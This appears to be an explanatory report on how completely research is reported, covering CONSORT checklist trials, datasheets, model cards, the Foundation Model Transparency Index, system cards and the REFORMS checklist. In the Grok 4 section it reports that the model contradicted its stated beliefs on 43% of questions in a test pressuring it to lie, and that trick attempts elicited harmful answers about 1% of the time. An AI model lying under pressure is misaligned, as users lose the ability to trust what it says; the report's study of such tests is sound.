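Authors explained why they ran a trial much more often than they described how they protected it from bias. Across all years, 96% of articles gave the scientific background and 89% stated the objectives, but only 16% described the mechanism of allocation concealment and 2% gave the location of the protocol. Completeness also varied by field, from 35% of items reported in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology. Some of the missing details may have been available in separate protocols or trial registries, which the researchers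 did not check.

The percentages depend heavily on the sample and the grader. Jiang, Vorland and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-TM*, annotated 100 trial reports by hand and found 76% of the CONSORT items they looked for. All of the trials were registered and had published protocols, so the investigators were probably more careful than most. The annotators also counted an item as present if the report gave any relevant information, even if it left out part of what CONSORT requires.

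*SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaced broad yes-or-no judgements with 119 detailed questions to try to capture such partial reporting. A newer language model performed poorly in a test on the full text of ten articles, but did much better in the main test, where another program first picked out the relevant sentences. The questions were more demanding than those Srinivasan and colleagues used, so the poor full-text result doesn't invalidate the earlier grades, but it suggests that the trend within one study is more reliable than the exact level of completeness.

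The larger study by Vinkers and colleagues had a similar result. They used software to estimate each trial's risk of bias from its published report. For allocation concealment, the average estimated risk fell from 63% in the early 1990s to 51% in 2010–18. The software agreed with human reviewers about 71% of the time on this item. It also put unclear reports in the same category as trials with poor methods, so the decline could reflect better reporting, better trials or both. Over the same period, the share of articles that mentioned CONSORT rose from 1% to 20%.

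Important reporting gaps persist in recent work. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions* (2026) covers 75 trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. Authors adequately described the flow of participants in 95% of the trials, but allocation concealment in only 33%.

In some fields, reporting has not improved in recent years. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* (Bralić, Puljak and colleagues, 2025) graded a random sample of 400 abstracts, published between 2015 and 2023 in highly ranked dental journals, against the CONSORT extension for abstracts, which had been available since 2008. Average completeness stayed near 40% every year, with no significant trend, although earlier studies had found some improvement in abstracts from nursing, psychiatry and critical care. Every dental abstract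 gave an adequate conclusion, but none adequately explained how the investigators had randomised participants, and only 22 adequately reported harms. Word limits may explain some of the gaps, since some journals allow only 250 words, but only one of the 400 abstracts named a funder, which takes just a few words.

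## What happens when a checklist requirement is tested in an experiment?

Researchers can test a checklist requirement by randomly assigning manuscripts to different editorial procedures, which avoids comparing journals that endorse the checklist with journals that differ from them in many other ways. In the main experiments, asking authors to complete a checklist or reminding peer reviewers of one made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their research. Papers improved when an expert compared them with the guideline and told the authors what was missing, but those trials were small.

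Checklist requirements are rarely tested in experiments. Blanco, Altman and colleagues (2019), in *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, searched the literature up to March 2017 and found 31 ways of getting researchers to follow reporting guidelines. Researchers had evaluated only 11 of them, in 86 observational studies and four randomised ones.

### A checklist that nobody compared with the paper

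The largest experiment, IICARus, tested a checklist for animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what authors should report about experiments on live animals, including how they assigned animals to groups and whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment. Hair, Macleod and colleagues worked with PLOS ONE, a large online journal, to test whether asking authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist would make them report more of this information (*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, 2019).

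Between March and June 2015, researchers randomly assigned 1,689 newly submitted manuscripts to two groups. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. The journal handled 844 manuscripts in the usual way. For the other 845, it told authors they had to complete the checklist, with a page number for each item, before their paper could go to review. But if authors sent no checklist, staff asked once more and then let the manuscript through, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the text.

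PLOS ONE accepted 340 manuscripts from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper came from, judged each one against 38 subitems. No paper in either group met all the subitems that applied to it. The median paper met 36.8% of them in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one subitem clearly improved, the description of how the animals were kept, such as their food, temperature and hours of light. This description was adequate in 52.1% of control papers and 74.1% of checklist papers.

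Those details help other researchers repeat an experiment, and authors can probably supply them in a sentence or two, but they reveal little about bias. The results for safeguards against bias were mixed. In the checklist group, 41.5% of papers stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the control group, but about 19% of papers in each group reported on blinded assessment. Hair and colleagues treated these two comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for significance. Only eight of the 672 papers covered randomisation, blinding, excluded animals and sample size together, and five of those were in the control group.

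The trial could have missed modest gains. The researchers set a strict threshold for each subitem because they compared 38 of them, and they planned the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single subitem. Failure to comply with the request is unlikely to explain the result, since 301 of the 332 papers in the checklist group came with a checklist, and the results for those papers were much the same. The request also increased the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

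### Tailored checklists, reminders and templates

Other researchers have tried giving authors a better checklist, giving the checklist to someone else, or giving it to authors earlier.

Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials*, tested a checklist tailored to each trial. They recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. When authors were revising a trial report, the editor directed them to a website that randomly gave them one of two versions of a tool. One version combined the main CONSORT checklist with the extensions relevant to their trial and helped them draw a flow diagram. The other helped only with the diagram. The website randomised 324 manuscripts, but the researchers could analyse only 197, mainly because many of the rest did not report randomised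 trials. The journals had clear instructions to send only trial reports, so some editorial staff evidently could not recognise one. Authors also chose the wrong extension, or missed the right one, for more than a fifth of the manuscripts analysed.

In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) report two trials in which they emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to request anything that was missing. The first trial used CONSORT and covered reports of randomised trials at seven journals. The second used SPIRIT and covered trial protocols at BMJ Open.

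Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried to reach authors sooner by recruiting researchers who were starting to write up a study. Half received a document template that listed the guideline's items under the usual headings and linked to examples. The other half received only a recommendation of the right guideline and some general advice.

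| What the researchers added | Manuscripts analysed | Completeness with it | Completeness without it | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored CONSORT checklist for authors | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| CONSORT reminder for peer reviewers | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| SPIRIT reminder for peer reviewers | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
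| Writing template for authors | 37 | 57% | 50% | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |

Completeness levels cannot be compared between rows because each team scored different items. All four differences favour the added help, but every interval includes zero. The first three trials were large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. For example, the WebCONSORT team had hoped for a gain of 15 percentage points, but the upper limit of their interval was 10.

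In the template trial, Struthers and colleagues aimed for 206 participants, recruited 130 and could analyse manuscripts from only 37, so their result is compatible with a substantial benefit or a small loss. In an earlier trial, a writing tool called COBWEB did make reporting more complete. However, the participants were students who wrote sections of a trial report from a published protocol during an organised session, which is very different from a busy researcher writing up a study over several months.

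### An expert who reads the manuscript

In an older trial at the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*) randomly assigned manuscripts to ordinary review, review with a suggestion that reviewers use a reporting guideline, review with an added statistician, or review with both additions. They analysed 115 papers on a quality scale from 36 to 180. Suggesting a guideline raised the score by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1), while adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7). The scale also covers style and organisation, so the gain was not purely in completeness. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled the guideline results with those of another trial at the same journal and again found no clear benefit from giving reviewers a checklist.

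In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of having an expert check manuscripts against CONSORT. They randomly assigned 24 trial reports submitted to BMJ Open, 12 to ordinary peer review and 12 to the same review plus a check by Blanco, who was then a doctoral student and had spent two years studying how to improve adherence to guidelines. Authors had submitted a completed CONSORT checklist with all 24 manuscripts, so the trial measured what checking adds when a journal already has the checklist.

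Blanco checked eight items that are essential for judging bias, including allocation concealment, blinding and loss of participants. He used each author's checklist to find the relevant passages, then wrote a specific request for every gap, with an example of good reporting. For instance, authors who had written only that their trial was "double-blind" had to state who was blinded. The editor sent these requests to authors with the other reviews in the revision letter.

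Two assessors who did not know which manuscripts Blanco had checked then scored the revised versions. On average, they judged 7.01 of the eight items adequate in the checked group and 5.68 in the other. The checked manuscripts had started with slightly fewer adequate items (4.35 against 4.85), and after adjustment for this, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised reached a perfect score, while three of nine in the other group improved.

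Some of the scores behind these averages are estimates, because editors rejected three manuscripts from each group after review, leaving no revised version to assess. The researchers gave each of these a final score of eight minus its starting score, as they considered rejecting a badly reported trial an editorial success. A manuscript that started with two adequate items ended with six. This rule is odd, since the worst papers gain the most, but the finding does not depend on it. Among the 18 manuscripts that authors revised, the difference was 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75). The difference would disappear if, after revision, the rejected manuscripts in the checked group had not improved and those in the other group had all reached a perfect score, which is unlikely given how the 18 revised manuscripts changed.

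The small scale of the trial is a more serious limit. One expert checked 12 manuscripts at one journal, and the assessors scored only the eight items he had asked about. The trial therefore does not show whether the rest of each paper improved or whether another checker would do as well. The best comparable evidence is a 2011 trial at Medicina Clínica in which an extra reviewer checked manuscripts against guidelines, but researchers disagree about the size of its effect. Speich and colleagues call it strong, while Blanco and colleagues call it slight and smaller than expected. Expert checking probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

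### What authors enter on the form

The BMJ Open authors had all submitted a checklist, yet their papers adequately reported only about four or five of the eight items before review. A small earlier study, *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018), helps explain how this can happen. It examined 12 randomly selected trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists alongside their papers. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, and none of their authors had used it. Of the other six checklists, only one completely matched its paper on six core items.

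In one case, the authors marked allocation concealment as reported on the checklist. The paper explained only that someone had made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one blindly for each participant. Readers could not tell how the investigators had kept the assignments hidden or made sure they followed the card.

Twelve papers are too few to estimate a precise rate, but finding problems in 11 of them is unlikely to be due to chance. If only half of all papers at these journals had such problems, a random sample of 12 would include 11 or more of them about once in 300 attempts. A completed checklist is therefore poor evidence that a paper is complete. It may even do harm, because editors and reviewers may feel reassured and read the paper less closely, as Blanco and colleagues suggest.

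Most of these mismatches could have happened without dishonesty. Harwood and colleagues combined 18 studies in which researchers described their experience of reporting guidelines. Some used a checklist without reading the paper that explains it. A few left out items they did not understand, and others misread an item and believed they had followed it. Some worried that admitting they had not done something would make their study look bad. Others had little reason to take the checklist seriously. One researcher had never known an editor or reviewer to challenge a claim that a paper met every STROBE criterion, and regarded the checklist as administrative busywork. These accounts come mostly from memory and from people who chose to comment, so they can suggest why checklists fail but not how often each reason applies.

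### Too long, too late or never checked?

The WebCONSORT paper reports no clear benefit and suggests that the checklist might have been too long and reached authors too late. The other experiments provide some evidence on both points.

Length alone does not explain the results. In the trials by Speich and colleagues, reviewers had only ten items to consider, yet completeness barely changed. In the WebCONSORT trial, the estimated gain was three percentage points whether authors selected extensions or used only the shorter main list, although neither estimate was precise. A short list may still make checking more practical. Blanco's check took a long time even with eight items, and Hair and colleagues recommend starting with a few of the most important items.

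Timing matters less for reporting than for the research itself. The BMJ Open authors received their requests after submitting their papers, and they still filled most of the gaps. Authors usually know how they ran their trial, so they can add a missing sentence at almost any stage. But they cannot hide an assignment sequence that doctors have already seen, or recover a record that nobody kept. A guideline can influence such choices only if researchers read it while planning the study. In the studies Harwood and colleagues reviewed, researchers tended to find guidelines more worthwhile when they used them early. There is little experimental evidence on this, however. In their 2019 review, Blanco and colleagues found no evaluations of attempts to improve reporting while researchers were in training, applying for grants or writing protocols.

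Lack of checking is the best of the three explanations, but it needs refinement, because Speich and colleagues asked reviewers to check, without success. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and busy, and they may know the guideline no better than the authors do. The reviewers may also have asked for missing details and been ignored, which the published results would not show because they cover only the final articles. At BMJ Open, by contrast, someone who knew the guideline read each manuscript and told the authors exactly what to add, and an editor's letter backed up the request. The trial cannot show which of these mattered most, but a form that authors complete alone provides none of them.

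Evidence from the Nature journals seems at first to contradict this. In May 2013, these journals began requiring life sciences authors to complete a checklist when revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics from other publishers. Among papers with animal experiments, the number that covered randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions rose from none of 203 to 31 of 181, or about one in six. In the other publishers' journals, the number was one of 164 before the change and one of 189 after.

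Hair and colleagues attribute the difference between the Nature result and their own to the Nature editors' heavy involvement in putting the policy into practice, whereas PLOS ONE sent out a form and did not follow it up. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody assigned journals to the policy at random. Authors may also try harder for a prestigious journal, which one researcher quoted by Harwood and colleagues gave as a reason for complying. The comparison with matched papers makes a general improvement in reporting an unlikely explanation, but other changes at the Nature journals could still account for the difference.

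Even there, five in six papers fell short, and the improvement in disclosure did not necessarily mean better experiments. Authors could satisfy the item on blinding by stating that they had not blinded anyone. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (2017) compares Nature with the journal Cell and finds no significant change between 2013 and 2015 in how often authors in either journal reported the sex of their animals. Nature now requires a reporting summary that includes a question about sex, but *The male default prevails in biomedical research*, an analysis of the journal's 2025 research articles, finds that authors still do not report it consistently.

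Harwood and colleagues call it short-sighted to concentrate on enforcement alone, because an editor cannot easily enforce an item that authors find unclear. Experts can find the items unclear too. In the IICARus trial, pairs of trained assessors agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether authors had specified the unit of analysis, such as a single animal or a whole litter, for at least one statistical test. In the template trial, two reporting experts needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to settle their disagreements. Guideline developers could reduce such disputes by testing the wording on researchers before publishing it, but few do.

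### The cost of checking, and whether language models could lower it

Blanco's check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. At the time of the IICARus trial, PLOS ONE was publishing about 5,000 papers with animal experiments a year. Checking them all at that rate would take 7,250 hours, roughly the working year of four full-time employees. That estimate covers only eight items and excludes the manuscripts the journal rejects. Some journals may consider the time well spent, and the medical journal Trials already uses expert reviewers for such checks, but a reminder email takes much less time.

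Software could do some of the checking. The 2019 review by Blanco and colleagues listed an automatic checker called StatReviewer among the possible solutions, and language models can now check a whole paper item by item. In the test by Srinivasan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was nearly always right when it marked an item as reported, but it missed almost a quarter of the reported items.

With those error rates, the model would be more useful to an editor than to a researcher who wants to measure completeness. Suppose a manuscript adequately reports five of eight items. At the same rates, the model would catch nearly all of the three gaps and wrongly flag about one item that the authors had covered. Authors could respond to a mistaken request by pointing to the right paragraph. A person could also review the model's requests before the journal sent them, which should take far less than 87 minutes.

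The calculation is rough, because error rates vary with the items and the papers. Judging whether an item is adequately reported is also harder than finding a mention of it, and a newer model did poorly in a small test by Jiang and colleagues that asked it detailed questions about full articles. More capable models have appeared since GPT-4o-mini, so accuracy may become less of an obstacle. But these studies measured how well a model reads papers, not whether authors respond to its requests. The most direct test would be to repeat the BMJ Open trial with a language model drafting the requests and enough manuscripts to compare its results with an expert's.

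Using a model to check papers would also leave two problems unsolved. A model that reads only the paper can detect that a sentence about allocation concealment is missing, but it usually cannot verify the sentence that authors add in response. It also cannot make authors respond. The BMJ Open authors had a strong reason to answer Blanco's requests because they wanted the journal to publish their papers. AI companies publish their own model reports, so they lack that incentive.

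## What do datasheets and model cards disclose, and are they filled in?

Machine learning researchers have developed their own disclosure formats. A datasheet describes a dataset and a model card describes a trained model, so that other people can decide whether to use them. One website now hosts more than a million model cards, but a 2022 survey of that website's cards found that most had no section on the model's limitations or on its test results.

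### Datasheets for datasets

A flaw in training data can become a flaw in the model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Developers struggle to trace such errors if nobody recorded what the data contained.

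Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics. The maker of a capacitor publishes a datasheet with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, which engineers consult before putting the part in a circuit. A datasheet for a dataset would serve the same purpose. Its creators answer questions about each stage of the dataset's life: why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, how they will distribute it, and who will maintain it.

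Gebru and colleagues filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of photographs for testing face recognition. It has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, taken from online news stories. About 78% of the people are male, 84% are white, and fewer than 2% are aged 20 or under. The people pictured did not consent to being in the dataset. The answers on whether they were notified and whether there was an ethical review are both "Unknown". Gebru and colleagues chose this dataset partly because its creators had documented it unusually well, so most other datasets probably had larger gaps in their documentation.

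The make-up of a dataset affects what a test score means. Suppose a system correctly recognises 98% of the white and Asian people in this collection but only 70% of the Black people, who make up about 8% of it. It would score 96% overall, but only 84% in a city where half the population is Black and the rest are white or Asian.

Datasheets are also meant to change how people build datasets. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read the questions before they collect any data and to write the answers themselves rather than generate them automatically. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and don't regard the list as a checklist. They also warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains.

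Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, with comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners, civil servants and lawyers. Product teams at two large technology companies also tried them out. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the datasheet. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. People who must disclose awkward facts may therefore respond better to specific questions about what they did than to a request to judge their own conduct.

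### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with each model they release. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers can give less detail about training data if it is confidential.

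Mitchell and colleagues mainly ask for results broken down by group and condition. A developer of face recognition software, for example, might report accuracy separately for men and women, for different skin types, and for bright and dim light. They also ask for results for combinations of groups, such as older women, because a model can work well on average for women and for older people but badly for older women.

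"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. The first is for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups, which an average error rate alone would have hidden. The second is for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly, while its fifth did much better, so a card for one version can mislead people who use another.

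CONSORT and STROBE cover studies that investigate a question, such as whether a drug relieves pain. A model card describes something that other people will use, so it is more like the leaflet in a packet of medicine than a trial report. Developers using the template are meant to state which data and metrics they used, why they chose them, and how uncertain the results are. But the template has no items for how many tests they ran, whether they chose the metrics before seeing the results, or which results they left out.

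The template also has few questions about how developers ran each test. This matters less for a smile detector, which normally gives the same answer for the same photograph, so anyone with the program, the photographs and the threshold for calling a face "smiling" can repeat the test. A chatbot's score also depends on elicitation, such as the wording of the prompt. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments. REFORMS, a checklist for studies that use machine learning, came after the template and is closer to CONSORT.

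### What developers fill in

The first large survey of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The survey used keywords to detect each card's sections.

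| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers of popular models filled in more sections, but most still listed no limitations. Software generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections from a standard template.

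These percentages measure how often a keyword search found a section, not how complete the section was. The search could miss sections with unusual wording, and it counted sections that contained little information. The researchers' analysis of topics found test results in only 27% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Developers who gave results tended to report averages for the whole test set, not the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted most.

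Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards lead more people to use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes on each. The researchers tracked weekly downloads of these models and 92 similar ones for three weeks before and after the cards were added. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, as they did for the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), with no significant change for the comparison models.

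The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second upload and affected the comparison models too. The experiment does not settle whether cards increase downloads, and it did not measure whether readers chose more suitable models. It suggests that the time needed to write a card is not the main obstacle, at least for a popular model with information already available.

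Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) finds that 67% of Hugging Face models had one, with a median length of 238 words. The evidence that cards have become more informative is weaker. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) finds that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability (how people can understand the model's outputs). The share covering metrics is far higher than in the 2022 survey, but the difference could reflect which models the researchers sampled and how they defined the category.

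*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers far more models. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components and properties, which software can compile from the model's page. The average score for model-card documentation across 97,940 inventories was 20%, the lowest of five categories. Some of the missing information may have been on the page in a form that the software couldn't use.

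### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most models on Hugging Face come from individuals or small teams. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) instead covers 13 companies that develop foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

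Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks.

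The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The latest average is much lower, but the latest edition measured different things. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. For example, companies could previously earn a point by describing their model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but they now have to list the capabilities they deliberately trained it to have.

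The choice of companies also lowered the average. The four companies scored for the first time averaged about 22, while the nine that had taken part in 2024 averaged about 49. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four tested for risks before releasing their model and published the results at release. None reported how much the test material overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

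The index measures what companies disclose, not how safe their models are. It also gives companies as much credit for publishing their terms of use as for publishing their risk tests.

### From model card to system card

An AI product usually contains more than a model. It may also include filters that block dangerous requests and a system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions to the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) therefore argues that developers should document the whole system, and credits Meta with formalising the idea of a "system card". OpenAI uses that name for its safety reports, while other companies still use "model card" for documents that differ greatly from the 2018 template.

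xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is a short example. It has seven pages of text and three tables of results, almost all of them on safety. The tests cover whether Grok 4 helps with crimes, whether it deceives or flatters users, and whether it has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Some of the results describe the whole system, because xAI included its system prompt in the tests. Training gets one paragraph, which names broad sources such as public internet data but gives no amounts. The card doesn't state the model's size or architecture.

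xAI's model card for Grok 4 contains some of the details that readers need to interpret a safety test. xAI states that it removed the safeguards for its tests of dangerous knowledge, and it gives the scores of human experts for two biology tests. On a test of practical virology, experts scored 22%, compared with 60% for the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to developers and 71% for the version on its website. xAI doesn't explain the gap between the two versions.

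The card also lacks the breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues considered most important. xAI tested in six languages whether Grok 4 refuses harmful requests, but published only combined results. When users tried to trick the website version into answering, it answered about 1% of the requests. If each language had an equal share of the requests and all the failures were in one language, that language's failure rate would be about 6%.

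Longer system cards have room for such details but can still omit the most important facts. Wan and colleagues offer a better comparison because they asked the same questions about every company. Anthropic and OpenAI each met 60% of the indicators on risks and 80% of those on safeguards built into the model. xAI, which they scored on the earlier Grok 3, met no indicators in either category.

### Publicity and fixed formats

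Companies write these documents themselves, so critics can reasonably suspect that they are partly advertising. xAI, for example, begins its card by announcing that Grok 4 achieves "new state-of-the-art performance". Wan and colleagues note that strong capability results help a company sell its model, while reporting risks could expose it to lawsuits. This may help explain why 12 companies published capability results and only four published risk results at release.

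But the cards also include results that make for bad publicity. xAI reported that Grok 4 contradicted its own stated beliefs on 43% of the questions in a test that pressures models to lie. When they proposed model cards, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, so they recommended using them alongside other safeguards, such as audits by outsiders.

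A fixed format can still help, because it makes omissions visible. Few readers of an ordinary article about Labeled Faces in the Wild would notice that it didn't mention an ethical review. In the datasheet, the question about ethical review appears with the answer "Unknown". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a tool that applies this idea to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It puts published information about them into a standard record, which shows readers what is missing and whether they can compare the scores.

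This works only if developers cannot change the format to suit themselves. Mitchell and colleagues let developers tailor the sections of a model card, and Gebru and colleagues tell dataset creators to omit questions that don't apply. If a developer drops a question without explanation, readers can't tell whether it was irrelevant or the answer was embarrassing. A standard that required developers to explain every omission would avoid this.

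Information may stay missing even when the omission is visible. Companies have disclosed little about their training data in all three editions of the transparency index. But some respond when an outsider tells them exactly what is missing, as authors did in the BMJ Open trial. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores in 2025, the average score rose by almost ten points, though there was no comparison group and some of the increase came from companies clarifying what they had already disclosed.

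Companies can also refuse to take part. Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure. Such disclosure may help regulators, but other readers see only what the company chooses to publish.

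## What does REFORMS ask of a machine-learning study?

REFORMS (Reporting Standards for Machine Learning Based Science) is a checklist of 32 items for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. For example, if a model can predict from brain scans who will develop dementia, researchers may conclude that the scans show early signs of the disease. Scientists in many fields now argue this way, and they tend to make the same mistakes whatever they study, as Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues explain in *REFORMS* (2023). The final version appeared in the journal Science Advances in 2024.

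### Data leakage

Researchers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest to estimate how well it would do on new cases. Data leakage occurs when the model has information that it would not have in real use, which usually inflates the test score. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, written by two of the checklist's authors, compares leakage to giving away the answers before an exam.

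Suppose researchers have two brain scans from each of 500 patients and randomly pick 800 of the 1,000 scans for training. About 160 of the 200 test scans will then come from patients whose other scan is in the training data. If the model has learned to recognise those patients by the shape of their skulls, it can repeat their diagnoses and get all 160 right. If it gets only 60% of the other 40 right, it will score 184 out of 200, or 92%, but it would be right for only 60% of new patients.

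The researchers could have avoided this by keeping each patient's two scans in the same part of the data. But readers might never notice the error, because "we used 80% of the scans for training and 20% for testing" describes both methods.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers that reported leakage in earlier research, affecting 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 affected studies in 30 fields. The share of studies with errors ranged from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

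These figures don't give an overall error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported problems. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they write that they suspect the total is far too low, partly because most reviewers read only the articles and did not check the code.

Leakage can overturn a study's conclusion. In four papers in leading journals, political scientists reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression. Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, which left out the necessary details.

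### The 32 items

The items are grouped into eight modules that follow the course of a study. The three items on study goals require authors to state which population their claim is about, why they chose it and why they used machine learning. If authors leave out the population, readers can't tell whether results from one memory clinic are being used to support a claim about everyone over 65.

Five items on computational reproducibility should allow another researcher to rerun the analysis. Authors must identify the exact dataset and code version, describe the hardware and software, and supply instructions and a script that regenerates every result. Others can then find programming errors that aren't visible in the article. The module is hard to satisfy, though. Kapoor and colleagues describe two editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the 12 papers in a special issue and succeeded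 with seven. Promises to share material later are a poor substitute. Another study they cite covered 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request, and 93% of them did not.

The seven items in the data quality module require authors to state where the data came from and who labelled it, what group they sampled from, why the data suit the task, how they defined the outcome, how many cases had each outcome, how much data was missing, and why the sample represents the population their claim is about. Readers can use the answers to spot conclusions that the data cannot support. For example, a model trained on dementia labels from insurance records learns to predict who gets a diagnosis rather than who has the disease.

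Under preprocessing, authors must report which cases they excluded and why, how they dealt with impossible or corrupt values, and every other change they made to the raw data. Exclusions can make a task too easy. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Six items cover modelling: which models the researchers trained, why they chose those types, how they tested them, how they selected the ones they reported, how they tuned the settings, and whether the baselines were fair. These details help readers spot when a model's advantage is exaggerated. Suppose researchers try 20 models on the same 200 test scans, and each would be right about 60% of the time on new patients. If the models' errors are independent, the best will score about 66% on average because of luck. Researchers can also make a new model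 look good by tuning it carefully and comparing it with an untuned older method.

The leakage module's three items require authors to argue that no information from the test data entered preprocessing or training, explain how they handled duplicates and related cases (such as two scans of one patient), and justify every input to the model. The last item could have exposed a flaw in a sepsis prediction model that Epic, a health software company, released to hospitals across the United States. One input was whether the patient had an antibiotic prescription, which doctors typically write after diagnosing sepsis.

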